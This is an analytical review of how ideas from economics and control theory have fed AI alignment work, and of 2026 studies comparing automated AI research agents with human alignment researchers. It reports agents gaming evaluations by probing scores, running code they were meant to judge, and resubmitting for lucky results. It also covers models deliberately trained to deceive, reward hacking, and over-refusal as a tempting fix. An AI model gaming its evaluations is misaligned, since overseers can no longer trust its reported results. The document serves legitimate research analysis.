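Economists have spent decades studying a problem closely related to AI alignment. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to pursue the principal's goals, and writes a contract that rewards the agent for doing so. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), written by a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics, compares this contract to the reward that a developer gives an AI system in training.

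A complete contract would specify what the agent should do in every situation, but almost no real contract does. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. People leave such things out because they didn't think of them, writing everything down costs too much, or no court could check what happened. Developers leave things out of rewards for similar reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed rewards are routine and mostly unavoidable, so developers should learn to design rewards that they know will be incomplete.

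The paper's most practical advice comes from 1991 work by Holmström and Milgrom. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore be better than a bonus. Likewise, a developer who can measure a self-driving car's speed, but not how considerately it drives, may get better results by rewarding speed less.

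A model by Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, makes it possible to put numbers on this. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and the weight it gives each one is

measured quality: λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true value

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × true value

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the system's behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that accuracy and pleasantness each have a true value of 1, but the evaluation can measure only pleasantness. Let λ be 0.5, and let the benefit of effort grow with the square root of effort, so that each extra unit helps less.

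| Reward for pleasantness | Effort on pleasantness | Effort on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The best division is half and half, so in this example the developer should not reward pleasantness at all. But that result assumes that the system has some tendency toward accuracy even without a reward, and that its total effort is the same whatever the reward. A real model might learn nothing without a reward.

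Wang and Huang also offer developers an index for predicting which qualities a system will overdo. The index is the weight the system gives a quality divided by that quality's true value. They claim that a measured quality gets too little effort if its reward is below its true value, because the index is then below 1. The second row of the table is a counterexample. The reward for pleasantness is only half its true value and the index is 0.75, yet pleasantness gets 69% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. It gets too much because its index is higher than the index for accuracy, which is 0.5. A developer who relied on the claim might raise the reward for pleasantness and make a flattering model worse.

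Their broader claim is that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation, and that no amount of patching will remove it. That may be true, but the problem can still be made small. Inoculation prompting, for example, reduces cheating without fixing the flawed check that encourages it.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can run only five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. In practice, though, one check can cover many combinations. For example, a developer can check whether a customer received the right refund without inspecting every step that led to it.

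Machine learning researchers had independently reached part of the economists' advice. When developers train a model on human ratings, they commonly penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, which weakens its incentive to exploit flaws in the ratings. The economists also specified which rewards to weaken. Some AI researchers use the economics directly. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that applied the principal–agent framework to rewards that omit some of what people care about.

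The other ideas in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper are further from being fixes. One comes from the economics of job markets, where a degree can show that an applicant is able because it is harder for a less able person to earn. Similarly, an AI system's willingness to ask for human input might show that its goals match ours, since human control interferes more with a badly aligned system's goals. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a badly aligned system could ask for help only where the answer makes no difference to it.

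Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most weight on an example about carrying boxes. A robot rewarded for each box will knock over a vase in its path, but a worker paid for each box will walk around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that other people would blame her for breaking it. They suspect that any robust solution will need AI that can consult human norms as the worker does. Developing that would take many years of research, and nobody could test it in two weeks.

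### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Economists have also worked on how to get honest answers when nobody can check them. Suppose a website asks customers to review a restaurant. Its staff can't tell whether a review is honest, but honest reviewers ate in the same place, so their reviews should help predict one another. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser turned this idea into a system of payments called peer prediction, a year after Prelec published a related method.

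Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction on language models:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate model, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely it is that model B would give the answer it gave.
3. The small model reads model A's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. Model A scores well if its answer made B's answer easier to predict.

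In symbols,

A's score = log Pr(B's answer, given A's answer) − log Pr(B's answer).

If reading A's answer raises the estimate from 20% to 50%, A scores 0.92 (using natural logarithms), and if it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, A scores −0.69. The process repeats for every pair of models and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the model that did the predicting had only 135 million parameters.

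The usual machine learning approach is to have another model judge the answers directly. Peer prediction did better, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In a separate test, judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked well with size gaps of more than 100 times. Peer prediction took longer, needing 20 to 80 hours on one chip for about 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge.

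This is the best example here of a useful idea from economics. The scoring rule is short enough to fit in a paragraph, and the results were clearly better than the baseline. But the rule repaired a fault that the researchers had created. Training ordinary Llama models in the same way hardly changed them, so the experiment doesn't show that peer prediction would make today's chatbots more truthful.

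The theory behind the method is also limited, because "honest" means only that a model reports what it believes. Models that share a mistaken belief can all score well by repeating it. Flattery could cause a similar problem, because if every model flatters the user, one flattering answer is a good guide to the next. A developer might avoid this by including some models that have not seen the user's opinion, which is the idea behind the sealed answer.

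The basic proof also assumes that all the models start with the same expectations about how they will answer. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a weaker result for large, varied groups whose expectations differ. They say the proofs do not cover models that collude, which remains a hard problem.

All three worked at an AI centre at Berkeley, not in an economics department. They say that work on language models underuses the economics literature on such mechanisms. Like most winners of the InnoCentive contests, they adapted a solution that someone else had already developed. The team did not need an economist to do this, but someone on it had to know that the method existed.

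### Steering with a feedback controller

Control engineers design systems that keep something, such as a car's speed, on target. In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier argues that alignment researchers should use control engineering methods much more. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware up to society, and suggests where different kinds of control could apply.

One place to try this is activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. To make a model less toxic, a researcher can compare its average activations on toxic and harmless text, then shift its activations towards the harmless average as it writes.

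Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that several popular steering methods are equivalent to the simplest kind of controller, in which the push is proportional to the remaining gap between the current state and the target. A cruise control that worked this way would settle below the chosen speed on a long climb, because closing the gap completely would remove the extra power needed to hold that speed.

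Engineers have had a remedy since 1922. It adds two terms to the first one:

push = *K*ₚ × gap + *K*ᵢ × sum of earlier gaps + *K*d × latest change in the gap

The second term keeps growing until the gap closes, and the third resists sudden changes. Engineers call this a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative.

Suppose a model's activations start 10 units from the target, and each layer moves them 1 unit further away. With the first term alone and *K*ₚ = 0.5, the gap goes from 10 to 6, 4 and 3, and eventually settles at 2. Adding the second term with *K*ᵢ = 0.1 eventually closes the gap, but only after the activations overshoot the target by about 1.6 units. The third term can reduce that overshoot.

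Nguyen and colleagues tested this on two models with 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic language. The table shows how often an AI judge rated the models' text as toxic, and how much this varied between runs.

| Model | No steering | Best existing steering method | PID steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 13.42% | 3.23% ± 0.44 | 2.90% ± 0.55 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15.00% | 5.09% ± 0.64 | 4.36% ± 0.81 |

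PID steering had the lowest rates, but the ranges overlap. A second AI judge, whose ratings varied less, also gave it lower rates, at 3.40% against 3.70% for Gemma and 4.90% against 5.73% for Llama. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it is small, because the best existing method had already achieved 97% of the total reduction in Gemma and 93% in Llama.

Machine learning researchers had therefore found the simplest controller without using control theory, and that controller produced nearly all of the effect. The main comparison also includes only other steering methods, so it doesn't show whether PID steering works better than instructing the model or training it further.

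PID steering has a simple formula that fits on one line. But using it requires access to a model's activations, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have, and its three constants need tuning.

Most of the listed affiliations are mathematics departments or AI centres. Control specialists then found a weakness in the method. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, point out that PID steering calculates its pushes in advance from averages over many examples. It is like a cruise control set for an average hill, which never looks at the speedometer. Skifstad and colleagues, who work in engineering and computing at Georgia Tech, instead measure the activations at each layer while the model is running:

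push = (target − current reading) × a direction calculated in advance

They choose that direction with a method from 1960 that balances distance from the target against the size of the pushes, because large pushes can damage a model's writing. The method also accounts for what later layers will do to each push. They report better results than other steering methods on several tasks, including reducing toxicity and making answers more truthful.

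Skifstad and colleagues are less positive about other attempts to borrow from control theory. Some needed extensive training and large datasets, and another approximated the model so roughly that it intervened too strongly and made the output worse. Skifstad and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their criticism suggests that knowing some control theory doesn't guarantee a good fix.

### What the guarantees cover

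Control theory's main attraction is that engineers can use it to prove a system will stay within limits. For an aircraft, they do this with equations for how it moves. A language model's developers also have equations for every calculation the model performs, but none that connects those calculations to whether a sentence is insulting or true.

Perrier's worked example avoids this difficulty by assuming such an equation. In the example, a model's safety score is a fixed, known combination of its weights (the numbers set in training) plus random noise, and a controller adjusts the weights. In one part, the controller also tries to keep the weights close to ideal values. Nobody knows the ideal weights for a language model, and a developer who knew them could use them directly, without a controller.

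Perrier discusses the objection that language models are too large and complicated for these methods. He replies that control theory has tools for uncertain systems, and that even a rough model can give useful safety limits. His reply is reasonable if someone can also estimate how wrong the rough model might be.

Skifstad and colleagues try to do that. They approximate each layer as linear, meaning its output changes in proportion to small changes in its input. They measure how well this works in several models and derive a limit on how far the steered activations can stray from the target.

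However, the limit applies to the activations, not to the text. The direction that separates toxic from harmless text is only an estimate from examples, so a reading could be exactly on target while the model insults someone in a way the examples did not include.

The proofs in Nguyen and colleagues' paper have the same limitation. They also describe what eventually happens as the number of layers grows. One of the paper's demonstrations used an untrained model with 150 layers, far more than most small models have, although it also included an ordinary trained model. Even in theory, the second term can cancel only part of the disturbance that keeps activations away from the target.

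The proofs are still useful for designing a better controller, and they can explain why a steering method falls short of its target. But they can't replace tests of what the model writes, so for now a steering method from control theory needs the same evidence as one found by trial and error.

### Whether the borrowed methods form a pattern

These methods look like scattered examples rather than a large class of missed fixes. The biggest improvements came under artificial conditions, in a simulated setting and in a model that researchers had taught to deceive. The controllers addressed a more ordinary fault, but PID steering improved little on what machine learning researchers had already achieved. The economists' advice to weaken certain rewards could still be a good simple fix, and it resembles something developers already do.

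The avoidable delays also look shorter than the age of the ideas suggests, probably about two years or less. Peer prediction was about twenty years old when Qiu and colleagues used it, and PID control was over a hundred, but the models in their main experiment date from 2024, and researchers were steering language models by 2023. Inoculation prompting, which needed no outside knowledge, could have been tested about 21 months earlier than it was. In these few cases, fixes from other disciplines took no longer to arrive than one from inside machine learning.

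That comparison includes only methods that someone brought over from other fields. It would leave out any idea in a psychology journal that no AI researcher has read, and there could be many such ideas.

Some older borrowings from other fields are no longer easy to recognize. Developers train chatbots on human ratings using reinforcement learning, which Perrier counts among the methods that link control theory with machine learning. One of the main tools of post-training therefore already has roots outside the field.

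The cases also suggest that an idea can cross between disciplines without many people changing jobs. AI researchers adopted peer prediction after reading the economics research, and a team of mostly mathematicians and AI researchers applied PID control. Specialists seem to matter more for getting the details right. For example, a team that included control engineers pointed out that a method presented as a feedback controller did not use feedback while the model ran.

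## How researchers' ideas compared with an automated search

Case histories cover only fixes that someone has tried. AI agents can now try many training methods cheaply, which gives another way to check whether researchers have left simple fixes untested. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared the ideas of 28 alignment researchers with the results of such a search.

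### How the search worked

The search covered ten failures: sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking, hallucination (claiming things that a given source does not support), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, the team picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had a lot of room to improve. Five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on that model in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same steps:

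1. Read the results so far, along with a survey of earlier methods that four other agents had compiled.
2. Choose a method and describe it in a short paper before knowing the result.
3. Send the code to a monitor, which rejects any method that uses benchmark questions or copies answers from a stronger model.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Get the scores and post them on a forum that all five agents can read.

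Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers worked out how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Suppose that training raises one benchmark score from 0.40 to 0.70, another from 0.50 to 0.90 and a third from 0.60 to 0.68. These gains close 50%, 80% and 20% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages, here the cube root of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 43%. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.60, the overall score would have been zero, however much the other two had improved.

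A method also failed if it lowered the model's score on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions so far that the new score's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the old one's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten probably isn't. A developer might therefore reject some of the fixes that passed.

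The team hid one extra benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The best methods also did better in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour and then grades the replies. The gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

These checks matter because results from a search that uses only one benchmark can easily be misleading. When the team ran separate searches against three jailbreak benchmarks, each search improved results on its own benchmark, but the winning methods barely changed results on other benchmarks on average.

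### One idea each, and no second try

Chen and colleagues recruited the human researchers through Surge AI, a data company. All 28 had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each chose the failure they felt most confident about fixing and had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method. They could use AI assistants to find papers and help with the writing, but the ideas had to be their own.

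The researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. A second expert reviewed each idea. The team then implemented it and trained the small model three times with different random seeds.

The researchers never got to see a score and try again, so the study compares their first attempts with the best result the automated search reached after a long process of correction. The average of 2.5 years refers to time in the field, and the study does not give career ages.

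The table shows the highest scores. Where it gives two human scores, one appears to be for an idea that passed the capability check and the other for an idea that failed it.

| Failure | Human ideas | Best human scores | Best automated score | Hours until the search passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51%, 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
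| Prompt injection | 3 | 2%, 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23%, but failed the capability check | 41% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |
| Privacy violations | None | – | 57% | – |
| Hallucination | None | – | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | None | – | 39% | – |

Anthropic's summary of the study makes the gap on deception look larger than this, at 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans. But the 85% averages only the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The summary also puts the best automated method 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which is consistent with 82% against 68% if the 20% is a relative difference.

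The automated scores are also somewhat inflated, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each is the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. That could explain much of the lead on deception or sycophancy, but not the lead on jailbreaks or prompt injection.

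The nine human ideas for social bias and reward hacking may have been useful even though they scored zero. The score is a geometric mean, so an idea that greatly improved two benchmarks and left a third unchanged would score zero. Agents, unlike the human researchers, could see which benchmark was holding a method back and fix that in the next round.

The result on reward hacking is harder to explain this way, because the agents overtook all five human ideas almost as soon as the run began. The agents' briefing may have helped. It gave the model's starting score on each benchmark and a one-line hint about what would improve it, whereas the human researchers had the rules, a list of benchmarks and worked examples.

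The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. At $150 an hour, a human idea cost up to $1,200. Running five agents for 48 hours, at $4 per agent-hour, cost $960, not counting the chips that trained the small models, and produced about 150 scored methods.

### A search that stayed close to the literature

The agents could choose any training method but explored a fairly narrow range. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that Chen and colleagues trace to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, a 2023 paper on training models with artificial examples. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

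These labels are broad, and methods with the same label can give very different results. The team reran the sycophancy search with restrictions. When the agents could use only ordinary training on example answers, their best method closed 6% of the headroom. Letting the model also learn from the word-by-word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%.

With no restrictions, the figure was 26.4%. The winning method trained the model on answers from a copy of it. The agents had steered the copy's activations away from flattery so that its answers would be better. The method combined published techniques, and someone counting broad families of ideas would barely notice it.

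Chen and colleagues report that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. They sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families and measured variety by Shannon entropy, in bits. A more intuitive version is

effective number of families = 2^entropy.

One bit of variety is equivalent to two equally common families, and two bits to four. During the runs, variety fell slightly while the best score kept rising.

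That is weak evidence against variety, because it tracks what happened within each run instead of comparing broad searches with narrow ones. The agents also gained about four fifths of the final score in the first quarter of the run, when they were exploring slightly more widely, but this doesn't show that variety helped, because easy improvements tend to come first in any search.

### Starting from human ideas

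A better test is to start the agents from human ideas. The team gave each of 30 new runs one human idea, told the agents to implement it faithfully and then improve it, and let them switch if something else clearly worked better. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

The researchers also varied the starting points of the five-agent teams, using the seven human ideas for jailbreaks. They did seven runs in which all five agents began with the same human idea, seven in which each agent began with a different one, and seven with no human ideas. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the margin was too small to rule out chance.

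Teams with five different ideas began with more variety, at about 3.7 effective families compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams had about 1.3 effective families in the second half of the runs.

This resembles the models in which groups that share results too freely agree too early. All five agents could read the same survey and leaderboard, so they had good reason to abandon an unusual idea once another scored higher. A varied start made little difference under those conditions. The experiment didn't test whether it would matter more if the agents stayed apart for longer, or if the ideas came from five disciplines instead of from people who had all worked on AI safety.

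Three Claude models rated the human ideas as slightly more unusual than the agents' ideas. They scored each idea from 1 to 100 on how far it was from published work and how surprising it would be to a researcher. Human ideas averaged 45 and 42 on these two scales, while randomly chosen agent ideas averaged 37 and 33. Claude may not be a reliable judge of how original its own ideas are.

Chen and colleagues then forced the agents to be more original by rejecting any method that a Claude judge scored 60 or below for surprise. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. The 23% was the ordinary search's best sycophancy score at the point of comparison, which later rose to 26%.

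The Petri conversations gave nearly the opposite result. The unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for sycophancy was worse than its ordinary counterpart and barely better than no training. With one run for each failure, this is only weak evidence that the agents' habits made them miss something. The results also suggest that an original method can do well on benchmarks without helping users much.

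### A few thousand simple examples

Small models may have faults that developers of larger models fixed long ago, so the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 a model slightly more capable than itself to work on. This was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training examples but not invent new training methods. It worked on all ten failures together and used Petri conversations instead of the benchmarks.

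In about 60 hours, the automated search tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set contained about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

This looks a lot like a simple fix. Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own training procedure, but that comparison overstates the gain. Sonnet chose its best set using the same kind of conversations that produced the 65%, whereas Anthropic's training has to address many problems that these conversations don't measure. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment examples. The result shows that a small set of examples can greatly reduce the measured faults, but not that Anthropic could discard the rest of its training.

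Larger gains often came from teaching the model to refuse more, an easy fix that goes unused for good reason because it can make the model refuse harmless requests too. In two similar week-long searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the best acceptable methods scored 21.6% and 38.7%. One method reached 48% on the 32-billion-parameter model, but it failed because the model refused too many harmless requests, which was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections for that model.

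### Untested versions or poor guesses

These results suggest two explanations for the gap between the researchers and the agents. One is that the good fixes lay within known methods, but people had not tested enough versions of them. The other is that people had searched badly and missed gains that even a first attempt could find.

The deception results support the explanation based on testing. The best human idea and the best automated method both centered on training the model to give its own honest answer even when a user pressed it to say something else. This is a form of consistency training, which researchers in the field already knew about.

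The human researcher's ideas and the agents' ideas differed mostly in the details. The researcher proposed concentrating on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agents added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. Such details are hard to get right without seeing results.

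Other findings point to easy gains. The agents' immediate lead on reward hacking is one, although the hints may have contributed. Another comes from methods that ranked in the middle. The table gives Petri scores, on which 1 is safest and 10 is worst:

| Failure | Untrained model | Middle-ranked method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

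An ordinary method therefore produced nearly all of the improvement in conversation. Chen and colleagues are cautious about this result because they checked only four methods for each of two failures. The result also suggests that the human ideas may not have been as far behind as their benchmark scores imply.

However, the team deliberately chose models with a lot of room to improve. Perhaps nobody had tried very hard to stop these small models from cheating or obeying hidden instructions. If so, easy gains on them don't show that the whole field has overlooked a fix.

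The results are more consistent with a shortage of testing than a shortage of ideas, at least for training fixes and faults that benchmarks can measure. They provide much less evidence about other remedies. The agents had to submit a trained model, so they were unlikely to try the sealed answer, which involves no training.

The study also doesn't show whether other disciplines would have helped. Its account of recruitment describes a pool of people screened for technical AI safety experience, but not what they had studied. The agents' survey of earlier work covered safety training, the causes and measurement of each failure, and recent related research, but had no separate part for psychology or economics. Adding one to half of the runs would be an easy way to test whether ideas from those fields improve the search.

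### An earlier search in which variety helped

An Anthropic study from April 2026 found a larger benefit from varied starting points. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how well a weak model can teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method as follows:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible student's score − weak teacher's score)

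The best possible student is the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the best possible student scores 80% and the actual student scores 70%, the actual student has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. This comparison is fairer than the one in August because the humans could see results and adjust. But two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, while the agents put in 800 and were free to invent methods.

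Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, one might examine the model's internals, while another might change how much weight each training example received. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. The undirected agents recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had, or somewhat under 69%, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

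Varied starts helped in April but not in August, perhaps because the April directions were broader. They kept the agents apart, whereas the August agents started from specific proposals and soon gave them up. The April agents also did much worse when they received a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The problem may also have mattered, since an agent's starting point makes little difference if many routes lead to a good fix for jailbreaks.

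The April comparison used one team of nine agents for each condition, while the August test repeated each condition seven times. The August result is therefore more reliable for jailbreaks, but it doesn't refute the April result, which involved a different problem and a different kind of direction.

The April researchers also say that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. They don't appear to have written these expectations down beforehand, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the worry that researchers dismiss ideas without testing them. Wen and colleagues ask whether a researcher needs good taste in ideas or just enough different ones. If experiments are cheap, testing many ideas can partly make up for poor guesses about which will work.

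An automated search is useful only if its results hold in other settings. The best April method, discovered on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but 47% on coding. The runner-up did well on mathematics and made coding worse. When the team tried a method from the search on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had recovered 78% on the original task, so the method that recovered 97% may not have been tested at that scale.

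Agents also cheat. In April, some found the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and others ran the code they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. In August, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. None of those 39 attempts produced a winning method.

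### Many copies, the same mistake

Running more agents may not produce more independent opinions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that agents with the same weights, training data and training process are likely to make the same errors.

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with how people combine evidence that an AI system is safe. In an invented example, ten papers each double the odds that a system is safe. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but may do little more than double them if all ten depend on one assumption about how the system works. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers can share biases too, and that papers by different people can share methods.

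The argument is mostly theoretical. The agents' tendency to settle on similar methods is consistent with it, but similar choices aren't necessarily mistakes. The August study also avoided much of the danger by choosing tasks with a clear score, so benchmarks rather than the agents' own judgment determined whether a method worked.

Some shared errors could still go undetected, because Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran the Petri conversations and graded them. If they all failed to recognise some subtle kind of flattery, the agents would have no reason to fix it and the grader would not penalise it. Benchmarks written by other people reduce this risk, but only for the behaviour they measure.

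Choosing what to work on is harder to check than any single fix. Bowkis and colleagues list judging whether a body of research is broad enough as a task where human judgement is systematically unreliable and no clear score exists. Agents can quickly search through versions of a known remedy once someone has defined the fault and built a test for it. If agents also choose which faults to work on, adding more copies of the same model may only make researchers more confident while the copies all overlook the same faults.
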